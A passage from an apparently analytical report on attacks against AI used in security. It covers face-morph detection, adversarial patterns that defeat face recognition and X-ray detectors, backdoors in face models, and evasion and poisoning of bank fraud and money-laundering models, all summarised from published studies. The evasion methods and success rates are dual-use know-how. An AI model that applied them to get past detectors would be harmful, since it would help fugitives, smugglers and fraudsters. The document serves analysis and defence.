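Paulo, Proença and Neves measured the effect in *Printed and Scanned* in October 2026. They printed and scanned 204 genuine photographs and 5,483 morphs made with six methods, then ran eight published single-image detectors on the scans. The detectors had been trained only on digital pictures. The table gives their equal error rates.

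| | Digital | Printed and scanned |
|---|---|---|
| Average of eight detectors | 11.00% | 41.85% |
| Detector least affected | 1.06% | 7.27% |
| Detector most affected | 5.10% | 77.51% |
| Diffusion morphs, average of eight detectors | 5.78% | 60.73% |

An equal error rate of 50% is no better than chance. The most affected detector had been the second best on digital pictures, but its error rate rose above 50% after printing. Scanning at half the resolution barely changed the average error rate, and a second scanner gave averages of 39% to 40%.

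After printing, between 81% and 99.5% of the morphs still matched both people at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, depending on the matcher and the morphing method. This is as expected, because the matchers are trained to ignore small differences like those printing introduces.

The researchers used only one printer, and an agency could train its detector on scanned pictures. The least affected detector was trained on simulated traces of blending rather than the output of particular morphing programs, which may be why it held up so well. An agency would have to test its own system in any case, because detectors fail in different ways. When NIST tested detectors on printed photographs in 2020, most flagged nearly all of them as morphs. Staff would notice that on the first day, but a detector that misses morphs could run for years before anyone found out.

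### Border guards and face-comparison experts

Morphs are hard for officers to detect because people are poor at matching unfamiliar faces, even in unedited photographs. In the largest test of professionals, *Analyzing Human Observer Ability in Morphing Attack Detection* (Godage, Løvåsdal and colleagues, 2022) compared 469 professionals, mostly government employees, from more than 40 countries with 103 students. Participants saw a trusted picture from an airport gate beside a second photograph and had to decide whether the second was a morph. The researchers had retouched many of the morphs to remove visible flaws. Most of the professionals then judged single photographs without a trusted picture for comparison.

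Accuracy here is the average of two shares, the morphs a person recognised and the genuine photographs they accepted, so guessing would give 50%.

| | With a trusted picture | Single photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Border guards | 64.7% | 55.2% |
| Passport, visa and ID case handlers | 63.5% | 56.7% |
| Document examiners, first line | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Document examiners, second line | 68.6% | 62.6% |
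| Document examiners, third line | 65.7% | 61.5% |
| Face-comparison experts | 72.6% | 64.6% |
| Students | 56.9% | not tested |

Only 30 border guards took part, so their average is uncertain. The experts' lead over other professionals was statistically significant, but the length of training in comparing faces or examining documents made no significant difference. The EINSTEIN Consortium's *Man vs Machine* (2026), a summary by an EU-funded research project, reports that the most senior document examiners led the first line by about eight points. In the original results, the second line had that lead, and the most senior group was ahead by only five points.

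Scores varied far more between individuals than between professions. Twelve of the 44 face-comparison experts scored above 90%, while the weakest scored 24%. At the May 2026 workshop, David Robertson, of the University of Strathclyde, made an argument that this result supports. He recommended that border agencies look for staff with a natural talent for unfamiliar faces, known as super-recognisers, and put them in frontline roles. In his research, untrained people accepted just over two-thirds of evenly blended morphs as a match, and teaching them about morphs helped only a little.

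The experts' 72.6% is not directly comparable with the 72% of morphs that NIST's leading detector catches, because the two numbers measure different things. On the measure that Godage and colleagues used, a detector that catches 72% of morphs and accepts 99% of genuine photographs would score 85.5%. This comparison is rough because the two tests used different photographs, but the four algorithms that Godage and colleagues ran on their own pictures also did better than people.

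The participants also knew they were looking for morphs, and morphs were common in the test. An airport officer may never see one in a career and has many other things to check, so performance at a real border is probably worse. But the EINSTEIN Consortium reports that examiners and algorithms together can do better than either alone, especially if examiners concentrate on cases where the algorithm's confidence is low.

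### A hundred morphs among a million travellers

Suppose a million people pass through an airport's gates and 100 of them are using a morph. Nobody knows the real number, but one in 10,000 is enough to show the difficulty. A detector that catches 72% of morphs and wrongly flags 1% of genuine photographs would give these results:

- Morphs caught: 100 × 0.72 = 72
- Morphs missed: 100 − 72 = 28
- False alarms: 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

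Of the 10,071 travellers flagged, only 72, or about one in 140, would be using a morph. If an officer spent ten minutes on each alarm, checking them all would take almost 1,700 hours, or about 23 hours for every morph caught. If only ten of the million travellers had a morph, the airport would catch about seven of them and still raise about 10,000 false alarms.

Sending every flagged traveller to a face-comparison expert would still leave many errors. If the experts judged morphs and genuine photographs with the same 72.6% accuracy, and their mistakes were independent of the detector's, they would wrongly suspect about 2,700 honest travellers and let 20 of the 72 morph users go.

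Fingerprints are a better way to settle the question. Some passports store them, and passport offices usually take them in person, so a shared passport contains the accomplice's prints and the criminal's will not match. Ngan and Grother recommend checking another biometric trait where one is available. They also suggest taking a new, high-quality photograph of the traveller. A genuine, fairly recent passport picture should then score at a normal level, so a score that stays low may point to a morph.

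The operator can also raise the detector's threshold, which reduces false alarms but makes the detector miss more morphs. NIST's public ranking compares detectors at a false alarm rate of 0.3%, which would mean about 3,000 false alarms in the example. Ngan and Grother advise agencies to weigh the likely number of morphs against the number of alarms their staff can investigate. They also mention that an airport could make its face matcher slightly less strict, so that the two systems together do not reject too many honest people. This would let more ordinary impostors through.

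Ngan suggests that, for now, agencies run detectors in the background and investigate flagged cases afterwards. Nobody would miss a flight because of a false alarm, and agencies might finally learn how common morphs are, but they would lose the chance to stop a traveller on the spot.

A passport office has more time than an airport gate to check a photograph, and often has better records. When someone renews a passport, the office can compare the new photograph with the applicant's earlier ones and search for matches among all the photographs on file. A genuine photograph should match the applicant with a very high score, whereas a morph may match two people with scores that are high but lower than usual, or only one if the other has never applied. Many offices already have the software for such searches.

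### Photographs taken under supervision

The most reliable remedy is for an official to take the photograph at the passport office, so that the applicant has no opportunity to blend it with someone else's. Ngan and Grother call this one of the most effective defences, though it may mean a long journey for people in remote areas. They suggest that trained and vetted staff at town halls or post offices could take the pictures and send them directly to the issuing authority.

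Unsupervised alternatives are less secure. A photo booth can send its pictures straight to the authority, but it needs presentation attack detection, since an applicant could hold a tablet showing a morph in front of the lens. A secure phone app needs protection against injected images as well. A photographer's studio can also sign the picture digitally and send it to the passport office. This stops the applicant from changing the picture but relies on the studio's honesty.

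Busch writes that Norway, Sweden and Hungary were taking photographs live at the application office by April 2023, and that Finland was introducing signed pictures from studios. Some German municipal offices also let people have their passport photographs taken on site. A 2019 EU regulation says only that member states "could consider" live capture for identity cards. Many other countries still accept a photograph from the applicant.

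Even a country that switches to live capture today will have older passports in use for years. Many passports are valid for ten years, so one issued with a morph just before a change in December 2026 could be used until December 2036. If a country issues the same number of ten-year passports every year, half of its valid passports will still carry unsupervised photographs five years after the switch. Busch wrote in 2023 that live capture was a good decision but would not solve the problem for at least ten years.

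A border agency also depends on how other countries take their passport photographs. Smugglers can recruit accomplices wherever the passport office still accepts photographs that applicants supply themselves, as they apparently did in Slovenia. Ngan and Grother suggest that an airport could reduce false alarms by skipping morph detection for passports from countries that supervise the taking of photographs. To do that safely, it would have to check whether each passport was issued before or after its country began supervising.

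## Misleading watchlist cameras and X-ray scanners

Unlike a morph, which works because it resembles two people, an adversarial example makes a model misread an image that a person would still read correctly. In principle, a wanted person could use one to get past a watchlist camera undetected, and a smuggler could use one to get a bag through an X-ray scanner.

### Small changes that add up

Let x be a picture, written as a list of pixel values, let y be the right answer, and let f be the model. A loss function L measures how wrong the model's answer is. The attacker looks for a change r to the picture that solves this problem:

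maximise L(f(x + r), y), subject to ‖r‖ ≤ ε

Here ‖r‖ is the size of the change, and ε is a limit small enough that the picture still looks the same to a person. Attackers usually find the change using the gradient, which shows how the loss would respond to a slight change in each pixel. They adjust the picture until the loss is high and leave the model's internal weights unchanged, whereas engineers training a model use gradients to adjust those weights until the loss is low.

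Simple arithmetic helps explain why such small changes can matter. Many face models take a picture of 112 by 112 pixels with three colour values each, or 37,632 numbers. A very crude model might multiply each number by a weight and add up the results, with all the weights the same size but some positive and some negative. If random noise nudges every number slightly up or down, most of the effects cancel, and the total typically moves by about √37,632, or 194, times the effect of one nudge. If an attacker chooses the direction of each nudge to match the sign of its weight, nothing cancels and the total moves by 37,632 times that effect, about 194 times as far as with random noise of the same size.

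Real networks are more complicated, but *Accessorize to a Crime* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2016) cites research that attributes adversarial examples to this kind of accumulation inside the network. It also describes an older explanation, that adversarial examples are blind spots, inputs so improbable that they never appear in training. On either explanation, a model can handle blur, poor light and random noise well and still fail against a deliberately chosen change.

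### In front of a real camera

A person walking past a camera can change only his appearance, not the digital image. His face turns, the light changes, the lens blurs the image and any printed pattern comes out in slightly wrong colours, so a change that depends on exact pixel values will fail. The attacker has to find one that works on average across many angles and lighting conditions, which usually means making it larger and easier for bystanders to see.

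The attacker also seldom knows the model. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2025) distinguishes white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the model's weights and structure, from black-box attacks, in which he does not. A black-box attacker can develop the attack on his own model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target. Attacks can transfer because models trained on similar photographs tend to learn similar features.

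In a classic 2016 physical experiment by Sharif and colleagues, three of the researchers wore eyeglass frames printed with patterns calculated to mislead face recognition models. They avoided being recognised as themselves at least 80% of the time. When they tried to pass as particular other people, two succeeded in about 88% of attempts, but the third, posing as the actor Clive Owen, succeeded in only 16%. The conditions favoured the attackers, because the researchers knew the models' internals, and one of the models they tested in person recognised only ten people and the other only 143.

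Later work confirmed that attacks succeed less often in physical conditions. In *Robust Attacks on Deep Learning Face Recognition in the Physical World* (2020), volunteers made 3,300 physical attempts at impersonation, and the success rate was on average half that in digital tests.

Three recent experiments tested concealment on models the attackers had not used to design the attack. Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, filmed people walking towards a camera. Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Camouflage*, took 1,120 photographs and ran them through ten research models. Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Reality*, used a commercial face recognition camera.

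| | People | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaznacheev and colleagues | 10 | The research model used to design the attack | 63% to 72% of video frames misidentified |
| Kaznacheev and colleagues | 10 | An unseen research model | 92% to 99% of video frames misidentified |
| Borsukiewicz and colleagues | 20 | Ten research models, nine of them unseen | Average accuracy fell from 99.5% to 80.2% |
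| Leonenkova and colleagues | 5 | An unseen commercial camera | 56% of attempts succeeded |

Unexpectedly, the attack by Kaznacheev and colleagues worked better on the unseen model than on the one they designed it for, probably because the unseen model is easier to disturb. In digital tests, a crude, unoptimised control defeated the unseen model in 68% of comparisons, but the other model in only 6%. The 99% figure therefore partly reflects the unseen model's fragility.

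Borsukiewicz and colleagues found the same unevenness on a larger scale. With their most effective pattern, accuracy ranged from 49% for the weakest model to 97% for the strongest. A random pattern lowered the average only to 94.9%, so the optimisation had some effect, but much less than a computer simulation had suggested. When the researchers used an image generator to add the same optimised pattern to photographs, average accuracy fell to 26%, compared with 80% with real people. Digital results are therefore a poor guide to what would happen at an airport.

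On the other hand, each person's pictures were all taken on one day in good light, so the unaltered photographs matched very easily. A watchlist may hold a poor, ten-year-old photograph, and then the fugitive's score is closer to the threshold before he does anything.

The test on the commercial camera is the most relevant to criminals, but also the smallest. Earlier methods succeeded in 24% to 28% of attempts on the same camera, so the new method roughly doubled the rate. However, the test had only five volunteers, so one unusual face could shift the result considerably. *Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey, calls transferring attacks to unknown commercial systems a central challenge, though it also describes physical tests that evaded four commercial anti-spoofing services, two mobile systems and two access control systems. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* (Wu, Rowlands and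 Wahlstrom, 2025) reports that attacks on image models in general worked less well in direct tests on commercial cloud services than published results had suggested. Those results included success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries to the model.

### Why hiding is easier than impersonating

Thinking of templates as arrows, which explained why morphs work, also explains why concealment is easier. Suppose a new photograph of a fugitive normally scores 0.7 against his watchlist entry, and the threshold for a match is 0.35. If something on his face turns his template by 60 degrees in a random direction, his score falls to about 0.7 × cos 60°, or 0.35. A larger turn puts his score below the threshold, and the system no longer recognises him.

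Almost any large change to a face template will hide a fugitive from a watchlist, but an impersonator needs a very specific change to match his victim. The impersonator starts with a similarity score near 0 against the victim. However far he turns his template in a random direction, the score stays near 0, because in a space of several hundred dimensions a random direction almost never leads towards one particular face. If both knew the ideal direction, they would need turns of similar size, about 24 degrees for the fugitive and about 20 for the impersonator.

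Impersonation attacks also transfer poorly to unfamiliar models, according to *SAP-DIFF* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025). The paper's own method did better against three research models, but the attacker has to query the target repeatedly and see the templates it produces. A passer-by would be unlikely to get those templates from a police camera.

A large watchlist makes concealment even easier because it needs a strict threshold. If the threshold in the example rises from 0.35 to 0.5, a random turn of 44 degrees is enough to hide the fugitive. Borsukiewicz and colleagues suggest that searches of very large databases may be more vulnerable than the setup they tested. Several of their volunteers could not unlock their phones while wearing the patterns, which the researchers attributed to the phones' strict thresholds.

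An attack's success rate per frame is a poor guide to whether a fugitive could cross a station concourse undetected, because a camera may capture dozens of frames as he walks past and one good match can be enough to raise an alarm. If the system misreads 65% of frames and the errors are independent, the chance that it misreads ten in a row is only about 1%. At 99% per frame, the chance is about 90%. Neighbouring frames look much alike, so the errors are not independent, and the true figure in the first case must lie between 1% and 65%.

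A fugitive travelling on someone else's passport has to match the passport holder's face while avoiding a match with their own, and *Rethinking Impersonation and Dodging Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (2024) shows that these aims conflict. Most altered pictures that successfully impersonated someone else still matched the attacker's own face when tested on a model that had not been used to create them. A border agency can exploit this by searching the watchlist with the live photograph as well as the name in the passport.

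Many people who want to avoid being identified by a street camera could cover their faces instead of wearing a calculated pattern. Borsukiewicz and colleagues acknowledge that this would usually give simpler and stronger anonymity. A pattern is worth the trouble only where a covered face would attract attention, and most of the patterns in these experiments would attract attention too.

### Backdoors in face models

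An attacker with access to the training data can also carry out a backdoor attack, adding examples that teach the model to give a particular wrong answer whenever a chosen signal, called a trigger, appears in the picture. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so a buyer will not discover the problem through an ordinary accuracy test.

*Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (2025) extends the idea to presentation attack detection, where a backdoor could make the detector accept a copied face as genuine. It notes that research on this threat is still scarce. Defenders have begun to look for the triggers. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025) is about finding triggers that would work in front of a camera, and *From Detection to Correction* (2025) proposes detecting a trigger in a picture and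 neutralising it with noise.

There seems to be no confirmed case of criminals planting a backdoor in a face model. They would need either to gain access to the developer's data or to publish poisoned data and wait for the right company to use it. An insider at the developer could do it more directly, so the risk depends partly on whom the developer employs and where it gets its photographs.

### The scanner's software and its operator

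A baggage scanner sends X-rays through a bag and records how much of the beam gets through at each point. Colours and printed patterns, which are prominent in an ordinary camera image, hardly show up. Everything in the beam's path overlaps in the image, so a full suitcase can be hard to read even when nobody has tried to hide anything.

The detection model is trained to recognise categories of items, such as guns and knives. It draws a box around each suspected item and assigns a category and a confidence score, and the system displays the boxes that score above a threshold. Prohibited items are rare, so false alarms are as much of a burden here as at a passport gate. Fewer than 1% of the images in one large research collection from subway stations contained a prohibited item.

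The effect of misleading the software depends heavily on which pictures the human operator examines. In a hypothetical case, the software finds 90% of prohibited items and an operator looking at the same pictures independently finds 80%. If the operator examines every picture, the two together miss 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%, of the items. An attack that cuts the software's detection rate to 40% raises this to 0.6 × 0.2, or 12%. But if the operator examines only the pictures that the software flags, and confirms every real item among them, the same attack raises the share missed from 10% to 60%.

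These numbers are invented, and real operators are influenced by the software. An operator who has used it for months may look less carefully at an image in which it has marked nothing. An airport that introduces automatic detection to save labour should therefore check how well its operators perform when the software is wrong, in addition to how often the software is right.

X-ray detectors have trouble even without an attacker. *Illicit object detection in X-ray imaging using deep learning techniques* (2025) says that detectors have made much progress but still fall short of what real inspection systems need. *CRaFT-XDet* (2026) cites a systematic evaluation in which detection fell substantially when the images came from a different source or were heavily cluttered. A model that does well on the manufacturer's machine may do much worse on an older scanner at a busy terminal.

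Deliberate attacks can reduce detection further. In *X-Adv*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) deceived several research detectors and a commercial inspection system in physical tests. The tests show that the weakness extends beyond photographs, but not how much detection a particular airport would lose, which depends on its model, scanners and staff.

It is even harder to draw conclusions about ports. These studies used images of luggage, whereas a cargo scanner scans a whole container of goods. Customs officers also have other information about a container, such as its sender, declared contents and route, which may raise suspicion even when the scan does not.

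### Bribes and container codes

Traffickers' known methods at ports are much less technical. Besides bribing staff, they misuse container reference codes, according to Europol. Each code identifies a container and allows a haulier to collect it, so a criminal who obtains one can send a driver to collect the container before its rightful owner does.

Misleading a scanner's model affects only one step of an inspection, and an officer may still look at the image or open the container for another reason. The traffickers also can't tell whether the trick has worked until either the load or the police arrive. A corrupt employee may be able to tell them whether customs have selected the container, and a stolen code lets them get the goods out of the port. Corruption therefore covers far more of the journey, although an employee can talk or ask for more money.

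The benefit of misleading the scanner also depends on how many containers go through it. If customs scanned 2% of containers at random, a perfect attack on the model could save at most two loads in 100. If they scanned every container, the same attack could save far more. Wider scanning is probably still a good idea, but it would give traffickers a stronger reason to study the software or bribe the person monitoring it.

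### Do real attackers compute gradients?

The port example illustrates a more general argument. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that actual attackers use simple tactics against machine-learning systems, and that this is why security staff have not prioritised defences against adversarial examples. The paper reasons that an attacker with several ways to reach a goal will choose the cheapest.

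In slides for a February 2023 conference, Apruzzese and colleagues reported that they had searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no real incident that was caused by an adversarial example. They also obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning model detects phishing websites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the model could not confidently classify some 9,000 pages. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. In a small sample of the rest, the researchers found evasion techniques that had been known for decades.

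They also argue that academic experiments usually attack a model by itself, whereas a real model is one part of a larger system. Facebook's spam detection, for example, had several layers, each combining machine learning with other techniques, and an attacker had to get past all of them. The system also delayed its response, which made it hard for attackers to learn by trial and error.

Published papers mostly measure the cost of an attack in queries and ignore labour. In a contest in evading phishing detectors, the winning team needed only 320 queries to the detector but was the last to submit its solution. The team in third place needed 608 and was the first to submit. Both relied only on their knowledge of the field. If the attackers' time is included in the cost, it isn't obvious which attack was cheaper.

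This evidence has two weaknesses. The phishing pages were ones the detector was unsure about, but a really good adversarial example makes a model confidently wrong, so it would not have been among them. The incident database can include only failures that someone noticed, and people are least likely to notice successful concealment. When Apruzzese and colleagues consider whether real attackers compute gradients, they concede, "We cannot prove it (yet)".

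Later work has not overturned their conclusion. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on software that detects network intrusions, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade such a system. It adds that simple changes made without knowledge of the model are more practical.

The best reply is that the cost of an attack is changing. An attacker may not need gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who makes random changes, keeps those that help and repeats the process. Kaznacheev and colleagues also worked without gradients, and Leonenkova and colleagues used publicly available face models to attack a commercial camera. AI agents that write and run code could now do much of the remaining work, reducing the labour cost that Apruzzese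 and colleagues accuse other researchers of ignoring.

But if attackers choose the cheapest route, they will use adversarial examples only when these cost less than the alternatives, and AI has made other attacks cheaper too. The groups in Hong Kong opened bank accounts by altering photographs on identity cards, which required no knowledge of how the bank's model worked. Bribing a port employee costs no more than before. Adversarial examples would become attractive if their cost fell faster than that of the alternatives, or if defenders blocked the alternatives first. The second seems at least as likely, since criminals would have fewer easy options if ports dealt with corruption and banks read the chip in every identity document.

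### What the defences cost

The most common defence is adversarial training. At each step of training, engineers create adversarial examples against the current model and teach it the right answers. In the notation used earlier, they choose the model's weights θ to solve this problem:

minimise the average over training pictures of [ max L(f_θ(x + r), y), with ‖r‖ ≤ ε ]

If engineers take ten gradient steps in the inner maximisation to create each example, training requires roughly 11 times as many gradient calculations as before. Kilany and Mahfouz confirm that the method takes longer than ordinary training, and add that the resulting model remains vulnerable to other kinds of attack. This is because the formula protects only against changes of the size and type that the engineers thought to include.

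Other defences leave the model unchanged and either clean each image before the model processes it or try to detect alterations. Cleaning can damage unaltered images and cause more false rejections, so some systems clean only the images that a detector has flagged.

Published success rates for defences deserve suspicion. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences accepted by a leading conference and got around seven of them. Many had made gradients hard to calculate, which stopped the standard attacks without removing the weakness. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) lists best results of 32%, 47% and 92% for three defences of object detectors. These results come from different datasets and attacks, so they do not show which defence is best. The defence with the 32% result performs almost as well as a normal detector on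 unaltered pictures, and its main drawback is that its mathematical guarantee covers few objects.

For face recognition, choosing a better model may be the cheapest defence. The gap between 49% and 97% in the test by Borsukiewicz and colleagues came from ordinary models with no special protection. A police force buying a watchlist system could ask for results on both altered and unaltered faces, though it would need to repeat the test as attacks improve.

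Adding another sensor makes the attacker's task harder, because a pattern that misleads a colour camera may not mislead an infrared one. For the same reason, scanners that X-ray a bag from more than one direction should be harder to mislead. But a second sensor costs money and causes more false alarms. If two sensors each wrongly flag 1% of honest people and staff respond to either alarm, they will have to check almost 2% of those people.

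Changing a scanner image cannot help a group evade random manual inspection. If customs open 2% of containers chosen at random, a group that sends 50 loads has about a 64% chance of losing at least one (1 − 0.98^50), however well it understands the scanner. But manual inspection is labour-intensive. At a port that handles 10,000 containers a day, officers would have to open 200, and if each took two officers three hours, that would be 1,200 hours of work a day. The selection must also be truly random and stay secret until the last moment, since an employee who sees the list could sell it to smugglers.

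## Getting past fraud and money-laundering models

A bank checks a customer's identity mainly when the account is opened, but it monitors the account until it is closed. Its software scores each payment for signs of fraud and searches weeks of activity for signs of money laundering. A criminal who has opened a false account, or gained access to someone else's, still has to move money through it without triggering an alert.

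Banks have far fewer reliable examples for training money-laundering models than for training fraud models. A customer whose account a thief has emptied will usually tell the bank, which can then train a model on the fraudulent payments. Laundering has no such victim, because the sender, the recipient and everyone in between may be working together, so a bank discovers it only through its own investigation or the police's.

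### From a payment to a decision

The models use features of the transaction, such as the amount, the time and the recipient's country, and of the device, such as whether the customer has used this phone or internet connection before. Behavioural features compare the payment with the customer's habits, and network features describe how money flows between accounts. For example, an account that receives small sums from 30 strangers and forwards everything to one recipient the same day looks suspicious, even if no single payment does.

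Fraud models need to account for each customer's habits because a €2,000 transfer may be routine for one customer and suspicious for another. In *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, Carminati, Santini and colleagues (2020) gave their models running counts, totals and averages of each customer's payments over periods from an hour to a month, along with whether the customer had paid the recipient before.

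A payment goes through if its fraud score is below the threshold. Otherwise, the bank may block it, ask the customer to confirm it or hold it for an employee to review. Laundering alerts usually take longer. An investigator examines the account and, if it still looks suspicious, the bank reports it to the authorities. Fixed rules often produce these alerts, and a model can then sort them. *Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Anti-Money Laundering* (2026) cites a model that removed more than a third of the false alarms from a rule-based system and kept 98.8% of the true ones.

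Carminati and colleagues put fraud at between 0.1% and 1% of the transactions in bank datasets, and estimate that a bank has enough staff to inspect about 1% of transactions. Suppose a bank handles a million payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent, and flags the 10,000 with the highest fraud scores. If it catches 900 frauds, the other 9,100 flagged payments are honest, so only about one in 11 flagged payments is fraudulent.

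### What a fraudster can change

Someone who alters a photograph to mislead a model can adjust every pixel, as long as people still read the picture correctly. Payments allow much less freedom. Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025), in *FRAUD-RLA*, divide the features of a card payment into those the fraudster controls (c), those he knows but cannot change (k) and those he cannot see (u). With a model f and a threshold t, he has to choose c so that:

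f(c, k, u) < t

The amount belongs to c, the type of card to k and the cardholder's spending history usually to u. Even a fraudster who knows the history cannot directly set the month's average payment to the value he wants. He has to find a series of real payments that produces it, and Carminati and colleagues point out that there may be no such series.

An attacker has little need to make a payment look normal to a person, because employees review only the few payments that the model flags.

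A fraudulent payment has to be worth making for the criminal. If a is the amount and p(a) is the chance that a payment of that size gets through, the criminal's expected takings per attempt are a × p(a). Suppose criminals attempt 1,000 frauds of €2,000 each and the model stops 90%. The 100 that get through cost €200,000. The criminals then adapt so that the model stops only 60%, but they have to cut each payment to €600 to do so. Now 400 frauds get through and the loss rises to €240,000.

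Four times as many frauds succeed, but the loss rises by only 20%. If the criminals had needed to keep each fraud below €500, they would have earned less than before. The share of frauds that get through is therefore an incomplete measure of how well either the model or the attack works.

Fraudsters have to find the best amount by attempting real fraud. Someone attacking an image model can test thousands of pictures on his own copy, but a card fraudster learns mainly from which payments the bank declines, and he may lose the card with each refusal. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023) describes related research on attackers who act on a live stream of data and cannot reverse a decision. Launderers get even less feedback, because banks are generally not allowed to tell customers they have been reported.

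### Robbing simulated bank customers

Carminati and colleagues tested evasion on about a million real transfers made through one banking group between 2012 and 2015. Experts had removed any frauds from the data, so the researchers added artificial ones based on known schemes. Their simulated thief controls the victim's online banking and has seen a month of the victim's transactions. He also has an older set of the bank's data, which he uses to train a surrogate for the bank's fraud model. He sends only payments that the surrogate classifies as legitimate. The recipient is usually a mule account that he cannot change, so he chooses only the amount and time of each payment.

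The researchers tried three strategies, ranging from 20 payments of €2,500 per victim to five of €15,000. They tested these against six detectors, each of which flagged the most suspicious 1% of payments. The ranges in the table show results across the three strategies when the thief knew nothing about the bank's model.

| Detector | Fraudulent payments missed | Victims with at least one payment flagged |
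|---|---|---|
| Random forest (many decision trees that vote) | 60% to 63% | 68% to 93% |
| Active learning (uses analysts' feedback) | 54% to 84% | 36% to 100% |
| XGBoost (trees that correct one another) | 80% to 87% | 26% to 69% |
| Neural network | 85% to 89% | 22% to 44% |
| Banksealer (in use at the bank) | 75% to 95% | 6% to 26% |
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum of features) | 98% to 100% | 0% to 5% |

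The right-hand column matters more to a thief, because one alarm may end the robbery. With 20 payments planned per victim, the random forest missed 63% of the payments sent but raised an alarm for 93% of the victims. With five larger payments, it raised an alarm for only 68%, and the thief got about 34% of the money he was after, compared with 16% when he planned 20. Stealing in fewer, larger amounts worked better here, the opposite of the example with the €600 payments. How criminals adapt will depend on whether the model reacts more to the size of payments or to their number.

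Banksealer's settings, which the researchers kept as the bank's analysts used them, may partly explain its poor results. It detected only 11.5% of the artificial frauds even before the thief adapted.

Knowing the features the bank's model used, or having its training data, barely helped the thief. With full knowledge he evaded every detector completely, because he could test each payment on an exact copy of the model before sending it. The researchers doubt that criminals could easily use the method, because banks guard their data closely and a good detector would probably catch the thief.

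### From a laboratory model to a live one

An attacker can falsify more in a loan application, because applicants supply much of the information themselves. In *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2021), Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues used 1,000 public records of German loan applications and treated the 300 rejected ones as frauds. They assumed that an applicant could not change four of the 20 fields, including age and credit history. They also steered the attack away from ten fields that an employee would probably check.

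Attacks designed for images failed completely at first because they stopped as soon as the risk score fell below 0.5, but this model rejected anything above 0.192. Once the researchers corrected the attacks' threshold, they succeeded with every application. In one case, changing only the status of the applicant's current account lowered the score from 0.275 to 0.127. A bank could verify that field, or might hold the account itself, so the perfect success rate depends partly on what the researchers assumed an applicant could falsify.

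Cartella and colleagues then tried the method on a fraud detection system in commercial use. Of 44 altered frauds, 35 received a lower risk score than the originals, but the system accepted only six (13.6%) without human review, far below the 100% achieved in the laboratory. With so few attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 27%. They kept the details of the system confidential, so it is hard to say why the attack succeeded less often there. The test is still one of very few published on a live system.

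### Learning from declined payments

Lunghi and colleagues studied an attacker who starts with no data and learns from refusals. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. The program proposed a payment, earned a point if the fraud model accepted it, and adjusted its next proposal. The table shows the average share of payments accepted in two of the tests. In the test on synthetic payments, the program could neither see nor change the history of the card or the shop. In the test on real European card payments from 2013, it could not control three quarters of the features.

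| Target | First 300 attempts | First 1,000 | First 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, synthetic payments | 24% | 25% | 28% |
| Neural network, synthetic payments | 80% | 93% | 97% |
| Random forest, real payments | 46% | 57% | 64% |
| Neural network, real payments | 88% | 94% | 96% |

In the experiment by Carminati and colleagues, the random forest was harder to evade than the neural network, although both caught just over 80% of ordinary frauds in the synthetic data. A bank that compared them only on past cases would have seen no difference. A bank may therefore gain more from testing several models against an adaptive attacker than from a small improvement in accuracy on old data.

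These success rates would probably be lower at a real bank. The researchers balanced their datasets so that frauds were as common as genuine payments. The program also earned the same point for a €1 payment as for a €1,000 one, so the results do not show how much money it would have made. On synthetic data, the random forest would have refused about 228 of the first 300 attempts, and the fraudster might have lost a card each time.

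### Changing the pattern of accounts

A graph model treats accounts as points and payments as arrows between them. It scores an account partly by its neighbours, so a group can try to change the scores of its members' accounts by changing whom they deal with.

*Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks* (Choi, Kim and Whang, 2024) simulates gangs that add new members to disguise existing ones. It uses data on product reviews, news articles and medical insurance claims, but not bank payments. On the insurance data, the attack raised the share of fraudulent claims that a general-purpose graph model missed from 28% to over 99%. For three models designed for fraud detection, the share rose much less, from about 16% to between 19% and 27%, when the attackers had only the general-purpose model to practise on. Against the largest groups in the news data, however, two of these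 three models missed more than 98% of fraudulent items after the attack.

*Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues, October 2026) reports the closest experiment on laundering. A simulated launderer could redirect his own illicit transfers to other accounts already involved in laundering, but could not change amounts, add transactions or alter honest customers' payments. Detection was measured by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is higher when a model finds more illicit transfers with fewer false alarms. It fell by up to a fifth when he redirected as many as half of his transfers, but by less than 5% when he redirected no more than one in 20.

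The data were synthetic, and the launderer knew the model's internal weights and every customer's transactions. Redirecting the same number of transfers at random did much less damage. A real launderer, who sees neither the model nor other customers' payments, would probably get results closer to those of random redirection.

Adversarial training removed much of the weakness and hardly affected performance on unaltered data. Other researchers are creating test data that simulates criminals adapting to detection. *TransXion* (2026) describes simulated launderers who add intermediaries, merge or split accounts, and adjust amounts and times according to a monitoring model's suspicion ratings.

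### When undetected fraud becomes normal

Customers' habits change, so banks retrain their models on recent payments. If a bank labels all unflagged payments as legitimate, a successful fraud enters the training data as an example of normal behaviour. A thief can therefore poison the model without breaking into the bank's records.

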